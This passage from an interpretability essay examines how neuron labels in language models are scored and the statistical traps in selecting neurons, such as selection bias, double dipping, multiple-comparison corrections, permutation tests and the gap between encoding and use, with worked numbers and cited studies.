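*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) illustrates the ratios with six pictures (two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo) and a neuron that fires only on pets.

| Label | Precision | Recall | F1 |
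|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 1 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| Cat | 1 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 0.50 | 1 | 0.67 |

Testing a neuron's label requires measuring both recall, the share of passages activating the neuron that fit the label, and precision, the share of passages fitting the label that activate the neuron. If a neuron responds to pets, the label "animal" can score well on recall despite being too broad, and "dog" can score well on precision despite being too narrow. The common check of showing people the top passages and asking whether the label fits measures only recall, so a label as broad as "contains words" would pass for any neuron in a language model.

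Oikarinen and colleagues proposed two sanity checks for methods that score neuron descriptions. They started with labels known to be good, then made each one too narrow by removing half of its matching inputs at random, or too broad by adding random inputs until it covered twice as many. A usable score should fall in both cases. Only five of 18 scores passed: correlation, cosine similarity, F1, intersection over union of the label and the neuron's firings, and area under the precision-recall curve.

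Most of the others failed because neurons fire rarely. If a neuron fires on 100 of 100,000 tokens, and a label covers those 100 plus another 100 where the neuron doesn't fire, the label is correct on 99.9 percent of tokens. But its precision is 0.5 and its F1 is 0.67.

Correlation is much less reliable when half of the test inputs are chosen because they strongly activate the neuron and the rest are random. When a label was made too broad, correlation fell, as it should, for 99.9 percent of neurons with uniformly sampled inputs, but for only 60 percent with the half-and-half mix. On neurons whose meaning is known in advance, such as the output units of a classifier, correlation with uniform sampling was the best of all the scores at picking out the right label. It scored 0.88, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.66 for the half-and-half mix.

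### What a high simulation score misses

The scores for GPT-2 and Llama are both of this weaker kind. Bills and colleagues tested each label on five top passages and five random ones, and Choi and colleagues used twenty top passages and five random ones. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) show in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* that such tests can miss a label that is too broad. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000" and its label is "the years 2000 and 2001". If one passage in 10,000 mentions 2001, the chance that any of the five random passages does is about 0.05 percent. The label will almost certainly get a perfect score even though its precision is only 0.5.

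The simulator predicts the neuron's activation on every token in the top passages, including tokens where the neuron doesn't fire, so a label as vague as "contains words" would score badly. A label that names the right word but omits its context can still score well. EleutherAI, a research group, gives the example of a simulator that marks "stop" wherever it occurs. If the neuron fires only on "stop" after "don't", the top passages will contain few other uses of "stop" that could reveal the mistake.

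Huang and colleagues tested 300 of the GPT-2 labels that had scored at least 0.8, the top 0.6 percent. To test precision, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit each label and write a sentence around each one. To test recall, they searched a large corpus for text that activated the neuron and asked GPT-3.5 whether the label covered it. Average precision was 0.64 and average recall was 0.50. The neuron labelled "days of the week" fired on "Wednesday" in one sentence but not on "Thursday" in another, and it fired in a sentence about the Declaration of Independence.

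The test is somewhat harsh because it counted any activation above zero as a firing, so a label that correctly describes a neuron's strong firings would lose recall for every weak one it doesn't cover. But this doesn't explain the missing Thursday, and counting weak firings, if anything, raises precision. Among the 300, labels with higher simulation scores did no better on F1 (correlation −0.1).

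Simulation scores have another weakness, discussed in a later section. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) found that automated scores for sparse autoencoder features often don't distinguish trained networks from random ones.

### Detection against random text

The most favourable recent results come from Tigges and colleagues, who used AI agents to label neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B by running experiments on each one. They gave a judge model a label and asked whether the neuron would fire in a given passage. The judge was right 95 percent of the time when the alternative was random text.

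To show whether a label is too broad, a test needs passages that are close to the neuron's subject but don't activate it. Random text contains few of these. Suppose a neuron fires on Colorado but is mislabeled "American states". If the test has 100 passages about Colorado and 100 random ones, two of which mention another state, the wrong label gets 99 percent right. If the random passages are replaced with ones about Utah, Kansas and Wyoming, it gets 50 percent. The label "Colorado" does well on both tests.

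The rarity of firings also affects how reliable the judge's flags are. Suppose a neuron fires strongly in one passage in 100, and the judge misses 5 percent of those passages and wrongly flags 5 percent of the rest. In 10,000 ordinary passages, it correctly flags 95 of the 100 that activate the neuron and wrongly flags 495 others, so only 16 percent of the flagged passages contain a firing. That share could be much higher if most of the judge's errors were missed firings, so reports should give both error rates alongside accuracy.

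A researcher can write the near misses by hand. For a neuron labelled "plural nouns", these might include the singular nouns "lens" and "bus", which end in s, the plural "children", which doesn't, and the verb "runs". If the neuron fires on "lens" but not on "children", the label should be about spelling. The top passages might not reveal this, because most English plural nouns end in s.

Tigges and colleagues used new text in another way, by having a model write passages based on the neurons' labels. These passages activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. This is good evidence that the labels capture something that drives the neurons, and the corpus alone could not have provided it. But as Oikarinen and colleagues point out, inputs generated from a label cannot show that the label is too narrow. For example, passages written from the Colorado neuron's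 label could activate it more strongly than any text in the corpus without mentioning tornadoes, which also activate it.

### Putting simulated activations back into the model

In a correlation score, a wrong guess about a neuron's activation counts the same whether or not the model depends on that activation. Tigges and colleagues therefore also measured how well a label can substitute for the neuron. They removed the neuron, which damages the model's predictions, and then replaced its activations with values that a judge predicted from the label alone. In the neuron's high-activation range, this reversed 73 percent of the damage that could be reversed.

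The 73 percent is a share of the ceiling on recovery rather than of the full increase in loss. If removing a neuron raised the loss by 0.010 and the ceiling were 0.008, the simulated values would recover about 0.0058, or 58 percent of the increase.

The strength of this evidence also depends on how much of the damage a trivial guess would repair without the neuron's label. Neuron C in the earlier example has an activation of about 6 on every prompt, so filling in 6 everywhere would repair nearly all the damage from setting it to zero. The right comparison is with the neuron's mean activation, or with values simulated from another neuron's label. If a neuron has low activation on most text, the mean will repair little, and a figure like 73 percent is then strong evidence for the label.

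*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) applies a similar idea to whole vectors from the residual stream. One model describes a vector in words, a second rebuilds the vector from the description, and training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction. Each description is about the whole vector on one particular text, so these descriptions complement neuron labels more than they replace them. Training does not explicitly reward faithful descriptions, and the researchers check them with other methods.

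### Labels and effects

A label can predict every firing and still not explain what the neuron does for the model. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that fires on full stops. It could help the model capitalize the next word or count sentences. The automated label of the "John" neuron also doesn't explain what that neuron does for the model.

Huang and colleagues tested neuron labels by changing the neurons' activations. GPT-2 XL completes "The year after 2000 is" with 2001. If neurons labelled "years" represent the year, copying their activations from this prompt into "The year after 2023 is" should make the model answer 2001. Across tasks involving numbers, verbs, times and places, the researchers swapped increasingly large shares of a layer's neurons, starting with those whose labels best fitted the concept.

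Neurons chosen by label did about as well as neurons chosen at random, except for numbers, where they did somewhat better. Neurons chosen by their measured activations did far better than either, so choosing by label had missed relevant neurons. In the first layer, the top 20 percent by measured activation accounted for 80 percent of the effect.

No single neuron changed an answer, but this is weak evidence about the labels, because even perfectly labeled neurons would have no individual effect on the answer if the effect were spread over hundreds of them. The labels also date from 2023. Shone and Dunlap detected harmful text using neurons they chose partly by automated description, which suggests that newer labels are more useful. It is worth writing two labels for a neuron found by a layer-level search, one for the text that activates it and one for what its output vector promotes, and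 testing each separately.

### The choice of text

All these measurements depend on the text a researcher runs through the model. In response to the Goodfire results, testingthewaters objected that the choice of dataset determines how hard interpretation looks, and that objection therefore applies to labels too. OpenAI similarly acknowledged in 2023 that its own labels describe a correlation, so even high-scoring ones could do very badly on unfamiliar kinds of text.

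Labels from ordinary text still have some value, because most of what a model processes is ordinary, and a label that fails there is unlikely to do better elsewhere. But two research groups could score the same neurons in the same way and disagree about how readable they are because one used encyclopedia articles and the other used jailbreak attempts. Choi and colleagues mixed chat with web text to bring out a wider range of behaviour. This helps, but a rare kind of text is still unlikely to supply any of the passages that activate a neuron most strongly.

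The hardest case on testingthewaters's list of texts to try is probably a prompt that sets up a new pattern for the model to learn from the prompt alone, such as a record of observations from a randomly generated process. Such a prompt gives its symbols their own meanings. If "Tuesday" stands for a position on a grid, it is unclear whether a neuron labelled "days of the week" should respond to it, so a researcher who cares about that behaviour has to record the neuron's activations on such text and write a new description.

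## Selection bias: picking the best of thousands of neurons

A neuron can score highly by chance. A researcher who ranks the 14,336 neurons in a layer and keeps the top ten will always have ten neurons to study, even if nothing in the layer is related to the behaviour. The ten may well get plausible labels too, since people readily find something in common among a few passages. To judge a ranking, the researcher has to work out how well the best neurons would score in a layer unrelated to the behaviour.

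### The best neurons in an unrelated layer

Suppose a researcher has 100 prompts, half with plural subjects and half with singular ones, and correlates each neuron's activation with that label. Even if none of the layer's 14,336 neurons has any real relation to grammatical number, about 5 percent of them, or about 717, will pass a significance test at p = 0.05.

A short calculation gives the size of the best correlations. Let r be an unrelated neuron's correlation on n prompts. Then atanh(r) is approximately normal, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1/√(n − 3). If we treat the neurons as independent, the k-th largest of N correlations is about

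|r| ≈ tanh(z/√(n − 3))

where z is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds, in either direction, with probability (k − 0.5)/N. For the best of 14,336 neurons, that probability is 0.000035, which makes z 4.14 and |r| 0.40. The tenth-best neuron reaches 0.33, and the ten average 0.35. If the researcher searches all 458,752 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B, z rises to 4.87 and the best correlation to 0.46.

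| Prompts | Best of 14,336 neurons | Average of the ten best | Best of 458,752 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| 100 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| 1,000 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.15 |
| 10,000 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.05 |

On 100 fresh prompts, the ten neurons' correlations average zero if the researcher keeps each neuron's original sign. Taking absolute values again would give an average of about 0.08 by chance. Using more prompts shrinks the chance correlations, but about 717 neurons still pass at p = 0.05.

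Real neurons are correlated with each other. If the layer therefore behaved like 1,000 independent neurons, the best correlation on 100 prompts would be 0.34 instead of 0.40. The average number of false positives would stay at 717, but the number would vary more from study to study. If all 14,336 neurons were identical, they would all be false positives in 5 percent of studies, and none would be in the rest.

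### Choosing and measuring on the same prompts

The example contains two errors. The 717 false positives come from making many comparisons, while the average of 0.35 comes from choosing and measuring the neurons on the same prompts. A stricter threshold can remove the false positives, but the measured effects of the surviving neurons are still too large.

Brain researchers confronted the second error in 2009. Functional MRI divides the brain into tens or hundreds of thousands of small cubes called voxels and estimates the activity in each, so the search is about as large as one through a language model's neurons. In *Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition*, Vul, Harris and colleagues (2009) noticed that many published correlations between brain activity and personality were higher than the reliability of the measurements should allow. If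 a personality test has a reliability of 0.8 and a voxel measurement 0.7, even a perfect underlying relation should give an observed correlation of only √(0.8 × 0.7), or about 0.75, but some studies reported 0.88 or 0.96.

Vul and colleagues asked the researchers behind 55 articles how they had calculated their correlations, and 53 replied. Of these, 28 had picked voxels because they correlated with the personality measure, then reported the correlation in those voxels from the same data. In a simulation with ten subjects and 10,000 voxels of pure noise, this procedure produced very high correlations. With so few subjects, a voxel needs a correlation above 0.7 to pass the threshold of p < 0.01.

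The error can also make an effect look specific. Vul and colleagues describe a study that correlated brain activity with jealousy in men and women. In the insula, the correlations were 0.88 for men and −0.03 for women. In part of the temporal lobe, they were 0.88 for women and −0.07 for men. The researchers had chosen each spot by its correlation in one sex, so only that sex's figure was inflated. Random data could have produced the same contrast. For the same reason, a neuron chosen using agreement prompts can look specific to agreement when it is then compared on other prompts.

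Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues (2009), in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, call this double use of data "double dipping". They found at least one case in 57 of 134 fMRI papers from five leading journals in 2008, though they did not conclude that the main claims of all 57 were wrong. In one demonstration, they chose voxels using all of their data, then split the data into training and test halves for a classifier. The classifier seemed to identify both what people saw and which task they were doing more than 90 percent of the time, but it did equally well on random numbers. When they chose voxels without using the test half, accuracy on the random numbers fell to chance. On the real data, accuracy fell to chance for the task but stayed at about 75 percent for what people saw.

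The same thing happens if someone picks the top 50 neurons using all the prompts and then cross-validates a probe on those 50. By the time the prompts are split, the test prompts have already influenced which neurons the probe can use.

Correcting for multiple tests doesn't solve this, as a second demonstration shows. Kriegeskorte and colleagues simulated a brain region that was equally active in conditions A and B and inactive in D. They located the region with a properly corrected test of A against D, then compared A with B in the same data. The comparison was significant at p < 0.05 in 20 of 100 simulations, compared with about five expected by chance, because the selection had favoured voxels whose noise happened to be high in condition A.

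Nichols and Poline (2009), in *Commentary on Vul et al.'s (2009) "Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies"*, called the criticism overstated and said the field already knew it had to account for multiple tests. Yarkoni (2009) agreed that the correlations were grossly inflated, but mainly blamed small samples combined with strict thresholds. Yarkoni's explanation suggests that a strict threshold can also make the inflation worse in neuron studies.

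### Other choices that add luck

The layer may also have been selected by chance. If none of a model's 32 layers carries information about the label and a researcher tests a probe for each on 100 prompts, the accuracies will vary around 50 percent with a standard deviation of 5 points. If the accuracies are independent, the best of the 32 will average about 60 percent. That layer's activations happened to fit the labels on those prompts, so its neurons will tend to fit them too. Correcting only for the layer's 14,336 neurons is then too lenient, because the search covered all 32 layers.

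This bias shrinks as the number of prompts grows. In *Readable but Not Controllable*, Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of hallucination in medical question answering. They tried two measures of activation at two token positions in every layer, and reported the best result from the same cross-validation they used to choose it. Their AUROCs (the probability that the detector ranks a random hallucinated answer above a random correct one) ranged from 0.77 to 0.86. With about 21,000 answers per model, the standard error is about 0.003, so picking the best of 128 independent combinations would add about 0.008 to the AUROC. With 100 answers, it could add more than 0.1.

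Researchers can also try several scores, thresholds and prompt templates. Five scores, three thresholds and four templates make 60 analyses. *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) calculates that 60 tests of effects that don't exist, at a significance level of 0.05, give three false positives on average (60 × 0.05). If the researcher publishes only the best analysis, readers can't correct for the other 59.

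*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) measured how far such choices can change a conclusion. Mahale ran 15,840 combinations of published settings on one task in GPT-2 small, and turned each resulting circuit into a standard statement about where in the model the behaviour arises and how many components it involves. Of the combinations, 7,561 produced a statement, and two of these statements chosen at random disagreed 73.2 percent of the time. The most common statement attributed the behaviour to early layers, and the second most common to late layers. The study covers only one model and one task, and it examined circuits of connections rather than lists of neurons, but someone who starts from "the important layer" should still check that other reasonable settings lead to the same layer.

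Grouping neurons after seeing the results also uses the same data twice. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* gives an example with recordings from biological neurons. In the unrelated layer above, a researcher could put neurons with positive correlations in a "plural" group and the rest in a "singular" group. Each group would have about 7,000 neurons, with average correlations of 0.08 and −0.08, and the difference would look very reliable.

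Finally, a paper may show only the neurons that are easy to interpret. The descriptions can all be accurate and still mislead readers about the other neurons. For example, Arora and colleagues hand-picked the neurons they showed for the Dallas question, though they disclosed this. Showing the whole top 20, or a random sample of the selected neurons, avoids the problem and requires only more space.

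### Prompts from one template

In the table above, every prompt counts as a separate piece of evidence. A hundred prompts of the form "The secretaries near the cars" are not separate evidence, because they share the same length, word order and the word "near". A neuron that responds to an incidental feature of the template will respond to all 100.

Suppose 100 prompts come from ten templates, each used for only one label, and activations on prompts from the same template have a correlation of 0.5 with each other. The effective number of prompts is

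n/(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where m is the number of prompts per template and ρ is that correlation. This gives 100/5.5, or about 18. With 18 independent prompts, the best of 14,336 unrelated neurons reaches a correlation of almost 0.8. Using each template for both labels removes much of the problem, but the difference between plural and singular prompts may still vary from template to template.

Treating related observations as independent is called pseudoreplication. Lazic (2010), in *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies*, found it in 12 percent of the papers in one issue of *Nature Neuroscience* and suspected it in another 36 percent.

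The remedy is to split and resample the data by family of related prompts, not by individual prompt. *NeuroActiSep* (Derogar Odolou, Nazari and Salehi, 2026) looked for neurons that predict factual errors and kept paraphrases of each fact in the same part of the data, so that no fact appeared in both training and test prompts. *Calibrated concept profiles* (Wilam, 2026) built prompts for each feature of the Python language from eight basic structures, or cores, with varied code around them. It estimated uncertainty by resampling the cores, not the individual prompts. This gives wider intervals, and narrowing them requires writing more templates, which is harder than adding nouns.

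### Stricter thresholds

The simplest correction for multiple comparisons is Bonferroni's, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. For one layer, a neuron needs a p-value below 0.05/14,336, or about 3.5 in a million. This keeps the probability of any false positives at or below 5 percent, no matter how the neurons are correlated. If the researcher tests each neuron for 100 concepts, there are 1.4 million tests, and the threshold must be 100 times lower.

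A strict cut-off also misses real effects. With 100 prompts, a neuron needs a measured correlation of about 0.44 to pass. A neuron with a true correlation of 0.3 has about a 6 percent chance of passing, and when it does, its measured correlation averages about 0.47, which is the inflation Yarkoni described. With 1,000 prompts, the cut-off falls to about 0.15, and the same neuron almost always passes.

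Holm's method gives the same guarantee and is slightly less strict. It multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on, stopping at the first result that isn't significant. Vankadaru and colleagues used it for 16 comparisons, where it helps a little, but with 14,336 neurons it makes almost no difference for those with the smallest p-values.

The Benjamini-Hochberg method controls something else, the expected share of false positives among the neurons that pass. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) writes it as an adjusted p-value. With M tests sorted from the smallest p-value to the largest, the i-th adjusted value is

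q₍ᵢ₎ = min over j ≥ i of (p₍ⱼ₎ × M/j)

and the researcher keeps every neuron whose adjusted value is below, say, 0.05. If 717 neurons have p-values up to 0.05, the last of them gets 0.05 × 14,336/717, or 1, which correctly indicates that chance alone would produce that many. If 100 neurons are to pass, the hundredth p-value has to be below 0.00035, a hundred times looser than Bonferroni.

This suits a researcher who wants a list of candidates and can tolerate a few mistakes. It works less well for a claim about a single neuron, since that neuron could be one of the mistakes. The standard version assumes that the tests are independent or positively related in a certain way. A version that allows any dependence between tests makes the thresholds about ten times stricter for 14,336 tests.

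*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) controlled the same share with knockoffs, which are artificial copies of the features that have similar correlations but carry no extra information about the label. A feature passes if a classifier gives it much more weight than its copy. Enkhbayar tested 512 of an autoencoder's 32,768 features for a relation to the sentiment of film reviews, and 129 passed at a target of 10 percent false positives. The 512 were the most active features, chosen without using the labels, so the choice added no bias of this kind, but it may have excluded rarely active features that matter. A weak but real feature can fail the test, so the results don't support Enkhbayar's conclusion that the other 75 percent of the tested features are noise or spurious.

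### Shuffling the labels

A permutation test on the maximum takes the correlations between neurons into account without a formula. The researcher keeps each prompt's activations together, shuffles the labels among the prompts, recalculates all 14,336 correlations, and records only the largest absolute value. After 999 shuffles, the p-value for a real neuron is

(1 + number of recorded maxima at least as large as its correlation)/1,000

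The method compares each neuron with the highest-scoring neuron in each shuffled layer, so it limits the probability of any false positive, as Bonferroni does. If the layer behaves like 1,000 independent neurons, the cut-off on 100 prompts falls from 0.44 to 0.39. The test takes little compute because the model runs only once per prompt and the shuffles reuse the stored activations.

Each shuffle has to repeat every choice that used the labels. If the researcher picked the best of 32 layers and three scores, they must pick again using the shuffled labels. Shuffling also has to preserve the structure of the data. For matched pairs, the researcher swaps labels within each pair. Prompts that share a template and a label are shuffled as a group, so they all get the same new label.

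A permutation test cannot reach significance if there are too few possible arrangements. *Uncovering Audio-Text Alignment in Large Audio-Language Models through Cross-Modal Concept Neurons* (2026) uses every ordering of a task's labels, including the original. Four labels have 24 orderings, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/24, or about 0.042. Three labels have only six, so the smallest possible p-value is about 0.167 and the result can never be significant at 0.05.

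Shuffling rules out only chance. If the plural prompts are all longer than the singular ones, a neuron that tracks length will pass easily.

### Splitting the prompts

None of these tests gives an unbiased estimate of a selected neuron's effect. That requires prompts that played no part in the selection. The researcher can split the prompts into three parts, using the first to choose the layer and rank the neurons, the second to set the number of neurons and any thresholds, and the third only once, to compute the published figures.

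Ke, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Neurons Reveal When LLMs Misuse Tools*, split their data 70/15/15 by prompt, so repeated answers to the same prompt stayed in the same split. They selected neurons on the training prompts, chose the detector's threshold and the strength of their interventions on the validation prompts, and fixed both before testing. Splitting also reduces the number of significance tests. If ten neurons reach the last stage, the Bonferroni threshold is 0.005 instead of 0.0000035.

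Splitting the data leaves fewer prompts for the test. With 100 prompts, only 15 remain, and a correlation measured on 15 prompts has a margin of error of about ±0.5. Vankadaru and colleagues had the same problem with rare hallucinations. Some of their test sets had fewer than 50 hallucinated answers, too few for a null result to be strong evidence of no effect.

Cross-validation uses the data more efficiently by letting each part serve as the test set in turn. Kriegeskorte and colleagues stress that the researcher must then repeat the selection for each part. Each repetition can choose different neurons, so the result evaluates the selection method rather than any one list of neurons. Derogar Odolou and colleagues chose neurons using one set of factual questions, then tested detectors built on those neurons with two other datasets, which is a harder test because a new dataset doesn't share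 the old one's templates.

Reusing a test set also makes it less reliable. If a researcher gets a disappointing result, changes how neurons are scored, and tests again on the same prompts, those prompts have become part of the selection.

### Layer-matched random sets

A researcher who selects ten neurons also needs to know whether ten others would have done as well. Layer-matched random sets, which contain the same number of neurons from each layer as the selection, provide that comparison. If the selection has six neurons in layer 20 and four in layer 27, so does every random set. Without this matching, a selection from late layers could outperform the random sets simply because late layers have more direct effects on the output.

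The comparison needs many random sets. Derogar Odolou and colleagues drew 250 for each selection size, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/251, or about 0.004. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026) used five, which can't give a p-value below 1/6, and acknowledges that five are too few for a calibrated test. Results can also vary a lot between random sets. When *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) repeated a similar control on attention heads with eight more random draws, the results hardly changed in one model, but in another the effect depended mostly on which heads were drawn.

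The comparison with random sets also needs fresh prompts. In the unrelated layer, the ten selected neurons have an average absolute correlation of 0.35 with the label on the original prompts, while ten random neurons average 0.08. The selected set would beat nearly every random set on these prompts even though none of its neurons is related to the label. Even on fresh prompts, beating random sets is evidence about the set as a whole but little evidence about any single neuron in it.

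### When a large effect needs no correction

Researchers who study neurons by intervention may object that selection bias is a problem for noisy brain scans, not for language models. They are right about claims limited to the prompts in the study. A language model gives the same result each time it runs on the same prompt, so patching a neuron measures its effect on that prompt exactly. If patching one neuron changes the answer on 90 of 100 prompts, that remains true after any statistical correction.

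Chance matters when the claim extends to other prompts. Suppose the effect of patching a neuron varies between prompt pairs with a standard deviation of 0.5 logits, and the researcher tests 100 independent pairs. Each neuron's measured average effect then has a standard error of 0.05 logits. Among 14,336 neurons with no true average effect, the largest measured average would be about 0.21 logits. A measured effect of 0.2 is therefore unimpressive, while an effect of 0.4 is eight standard errors from zero and passes any of the corrections above.

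Large effects from whole groups of neurons can be equally safe from selection bias. *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs* (2025) reports that disabling 5,228 neurons selected for grammar changed the next word's grammatical category 41.2 percent of the time, compared with 3.6 percent for random neurons from the same layers. With 200 test samples per category, luck can't explain that gap. But the result doesn't show that each of the 5,228 is a grammar neuron, because it would look much the same if a thousand of them caused nearly all of the effect and the rest had been selected by chance.

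Even when the effect is certainly real, its reported size will usually shrink on new prompts. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for the expected excess of the best of K measured effects over its true value:

(1 − h²) × σ × κ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the measured effects, h² is the share of their variance that reflects true differences, and κ is the expected maximum of K standard normal variables, about 3.95 when K = 14,336.

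Suppose the neurons' true correlations with a label have a standard deviation of 0.075. On 100 prompts, noise adds a standard deviation of about 0.1, so σ is 0.125 and h² is 0.36. The best neuron's measured correlation averages 0.49, but its true correlation averages only about 0.18. On 1,000 prompts, the measured value averages 0.32 and the true value 0.27. The selected neuron's correlation is real in both cases, but with 100 prompts the measured value is almost three times the true one.

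## Information a neuron encodes and information the model uses

Testing a neuron on fresh prompts with strict thresholds can show that it predicts grammatical number, but not that the model relies on it to choose a verb. A neuron encodes a property if we can predict the property from its activation. The model uses the neuron for a task if changing the activation changes how the model does the task.

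A neuron can perfectly encode whether a subject is singular or plural without affecting which verb the model predicts. Suppose a neuron's activation is 2 after every plural subject and 0 after every singular one. Its output vector has no projection onto the difference between the unembedding vectors for "are" and "is", and nothing in the later layers that affects the verb reads the direction it writes to. If we set its activation to 0 on "The parents", the model's preference for "are" would not change. The neuron may still affect other predictions, such as the choice between "their" and "its" later in the sentence.

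Neurons like this are probably common, because all the neurons in a layer take their input from the same residual stream. If an earlier layer adds a vector δ to the stream after plural subjects, the gate input of neuron i changes by gᵢ·δ, which is almost never exactly zero. Thousands of neurons therefore carry some trace of grammatical number, including many whose output is unrelated to it.

### Three rankings, tested by prediction and by intervention

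Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, tested whether the neurons that best predict a property are also the ones the model uses. They worked mainly with multilingual BERT, and their "neurons" were the 768 coordinates of a layer's output, not hidden units of an MLP. They compared three rankings:

- Linear ranks coordinates by the size of their probe weights, as Dalvi and colleagues did.
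- Gaussian fits a bell curve to each coordinate for each value of the property, then repeatedly adds the coordinate that most improves a classifier built on those curves.
- Probeless uses no classifier, only the difference in means.

Researchers usually judge a ranking by training a probe on its top k coordinates and reporting the accuracy. But a good probe can be accurate even when the ranking is bad. To separate the two effects, Antverg and Belinkov tested both the linear and the Gaussian probe on seven orderings: the three rankings, the same three reversed, and a random one. They did this for 156 combinations of language, grammatical attribute and layer.

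In almost half of the combinations, every ranking did better than a random order, which did better than every reversed ranking. In the others, the choice of probe could matter more than the ranking. The Gaussian probe sometimes did better with a random or even a reversed order than the linear probe did with its own best coordinates, but it sometimes fitted the data so badly that it did worse than a linear probe with a random or reversed order. Some of the Gaussian probe's accuracy also seemed to come from memorising words, since the gap between its accuracy on the real task and on a control task with random labels was smaller than the linear probe's.

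For the second test, the researchers changed the top-ranked coordinates and ran the remaining layers. They wanted the model to output the same word with a different value of the attribute. When they tried to change the tense of "makes", "made" counted as a success and "prepared" as a failure. Setting coordinates to zero revealed little. In layer 2, zeroing about 400 of the 768 usually left the output unchanged, and zeroing more mostly produced common words or stray punctuation.

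Shifting the coordinates towards their mean for the other value worked much better than zeroing them. For Spanish gender in layer 2, shifting the top 50 Probeless coordinates changed the gender and nothing else in 37 percent of words, while zeroing the same 50 changed the gender of none. The table gives the share of words in which only the attribute changed, and the number of coordinates after which adding more didn't help.

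| Attribute and layer | Linear | Gaussian | Probeless |
|---|---|---|---|
| English tense, layer 12 | 51% with 60 | 41% with 120 | 46% with 30 |
| Spanish number, layer 12 | 23% with 150 | 16% with 140 | 40% with 80 |
| Spanish gender, layer 2 | 29% with 50 | 25% with 80 | 37% with 50 |

The Gaussian ranking, which was the best at prediction with few coordinates, was usually the worst at changing the output. Probeless was usually behind in prediction but was the best at changing the output. The test somewhat favours Probeless because it shifts each coordinate in proportion to the difference in means, which Probeless also ranks by, so the coordinates Probeless ranks highest are shifted the most. The top coordinate also moved by eight times that difference, probably far outside its normal range. The later layers clearly respond to these coordinates, but the test doesn't show that the model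 depends on them at ordinary values.

Earlier work on image classifiers had found a similar problem. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, found that a unit's selectivity for one class of image poorly predicted how much overall accuracy fell when they deleted the unit. Zhou, Sun and colleagues confirmed this later that year in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, but also found that selectivity did help predict the drop in accuracy on individual classes. An average over all inputs, whether of accuracy or loss, can hide damage to a single class or behaviour.

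### The claim about hallucination neurons

A language model hallucinates when it gives a plausible but false answer. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, reported that fewer than one neuron in a thousand can predict when this will happen. They sampled ten answers to each question from TriviaQA, a general-knowledge quiz, and kept 1,000 questions that the model always got right and 1,000 that it always got wrong. They then measured each neuron's share of its layer's output while the model wrote the answer:

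|hᵢ| ‖wᵢ‖ / ‖MLP(x)‖

This uses only the length of the output vector, so it measures how much a neuron adds but not what it adds. The "H-neurons" are those with positive weights in a probe trained with a penalty that drives most weights to zero. Llama-3.1-8B had about nine of them.

Each cell in the table gives the accuracy of a probe on random neurons, then that of a probe on the same number of selected neurons. BioASQ consists of biomedical questions, and the last column covers questions about things that don't exist, such as an invented medicine.

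| Model | TriviaQA | BioASQ | Invented things |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 61.7 → 78.4% | 59.4 → 75.5% | 80.9 → 91.1% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 65.2 → 83.6% | 61.8 → 72.0% | 58.2 → 95.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 56.1 → 70.1% | 52.9 → 66.0% | 50.6 → 43.1% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 68.4 → 82.7% | 66.9 → 74.3% | 69.6 → 96.7% |

Gao and colleagues then multiplied the H-neurons' activations by factors from 0 to 3. As the factor rose, the models generally became more likely to accept false premises, adopt false information from the prompt, abandon correct answers when challenged, and follow harmful instructions. The researchers concluded that H-neurons cause "over-compliance", and that hallucination is one form of it.

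The detection results are good evidence that these neurons encode something about wrong answers, but the evidence that the model uses this information is weaker. None of the four tests measures how often the model gives false answers to ordinary factual questions, which is what the neurons were supposed to explain. The main results also lack a comparison with random neurons scaled by the same factors, and tripling the activations of any set of neurons might make a model less careful.

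### Why a few hundred random neurons do almost as well

Two later studies found that selected neurons have little advantage over random ones once the sets are large. In a study of medical question answering, Vankadaru and colleagues trained probes on one layer of each of four models. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the best probe had an AUROC of 0.863, and 500 random neurons from the same layer reached 0.859. The gap was no larger than 0.007 in the three medical models. Selection helped mainly in sets of fewer than about 50 neurons and made no difference by about 300.

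Derogar Odolou and colleagues looked for neurons that predict a false answer before the model starts writing it. On the dataset they used to select the neurons, probes on thousands of selected neurons had AUROCs of 0.825 for Mistral, 0.738 for Qwen and 0.753 for Llama. Probes on equally large random sets of neurons did slightly better, at 0.829, 0.753 and 0.768.

A simple model explains this pattern. Suppose the layer's input contains one noisy signal that differs by 1.5 standard deviations between correct and hallucinated answers. Reading this signal directly gives an AUROC of 0.86. Each ordinary neuron has a correlation of 0.1 with the signal, each of the best neurons has a correlation of 0.3, and everything else in their activations is independent noise. If a probe adds up k neurons that each have correlation a with the signal, the two kinds of answer differ by

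1.5 × a√k / √(1 + (k − 1)a²)

standard deviations, which gives these AUROCs:

| Neurons in the probe | Ordinary neurons | Best neurons |
|---|---|---|
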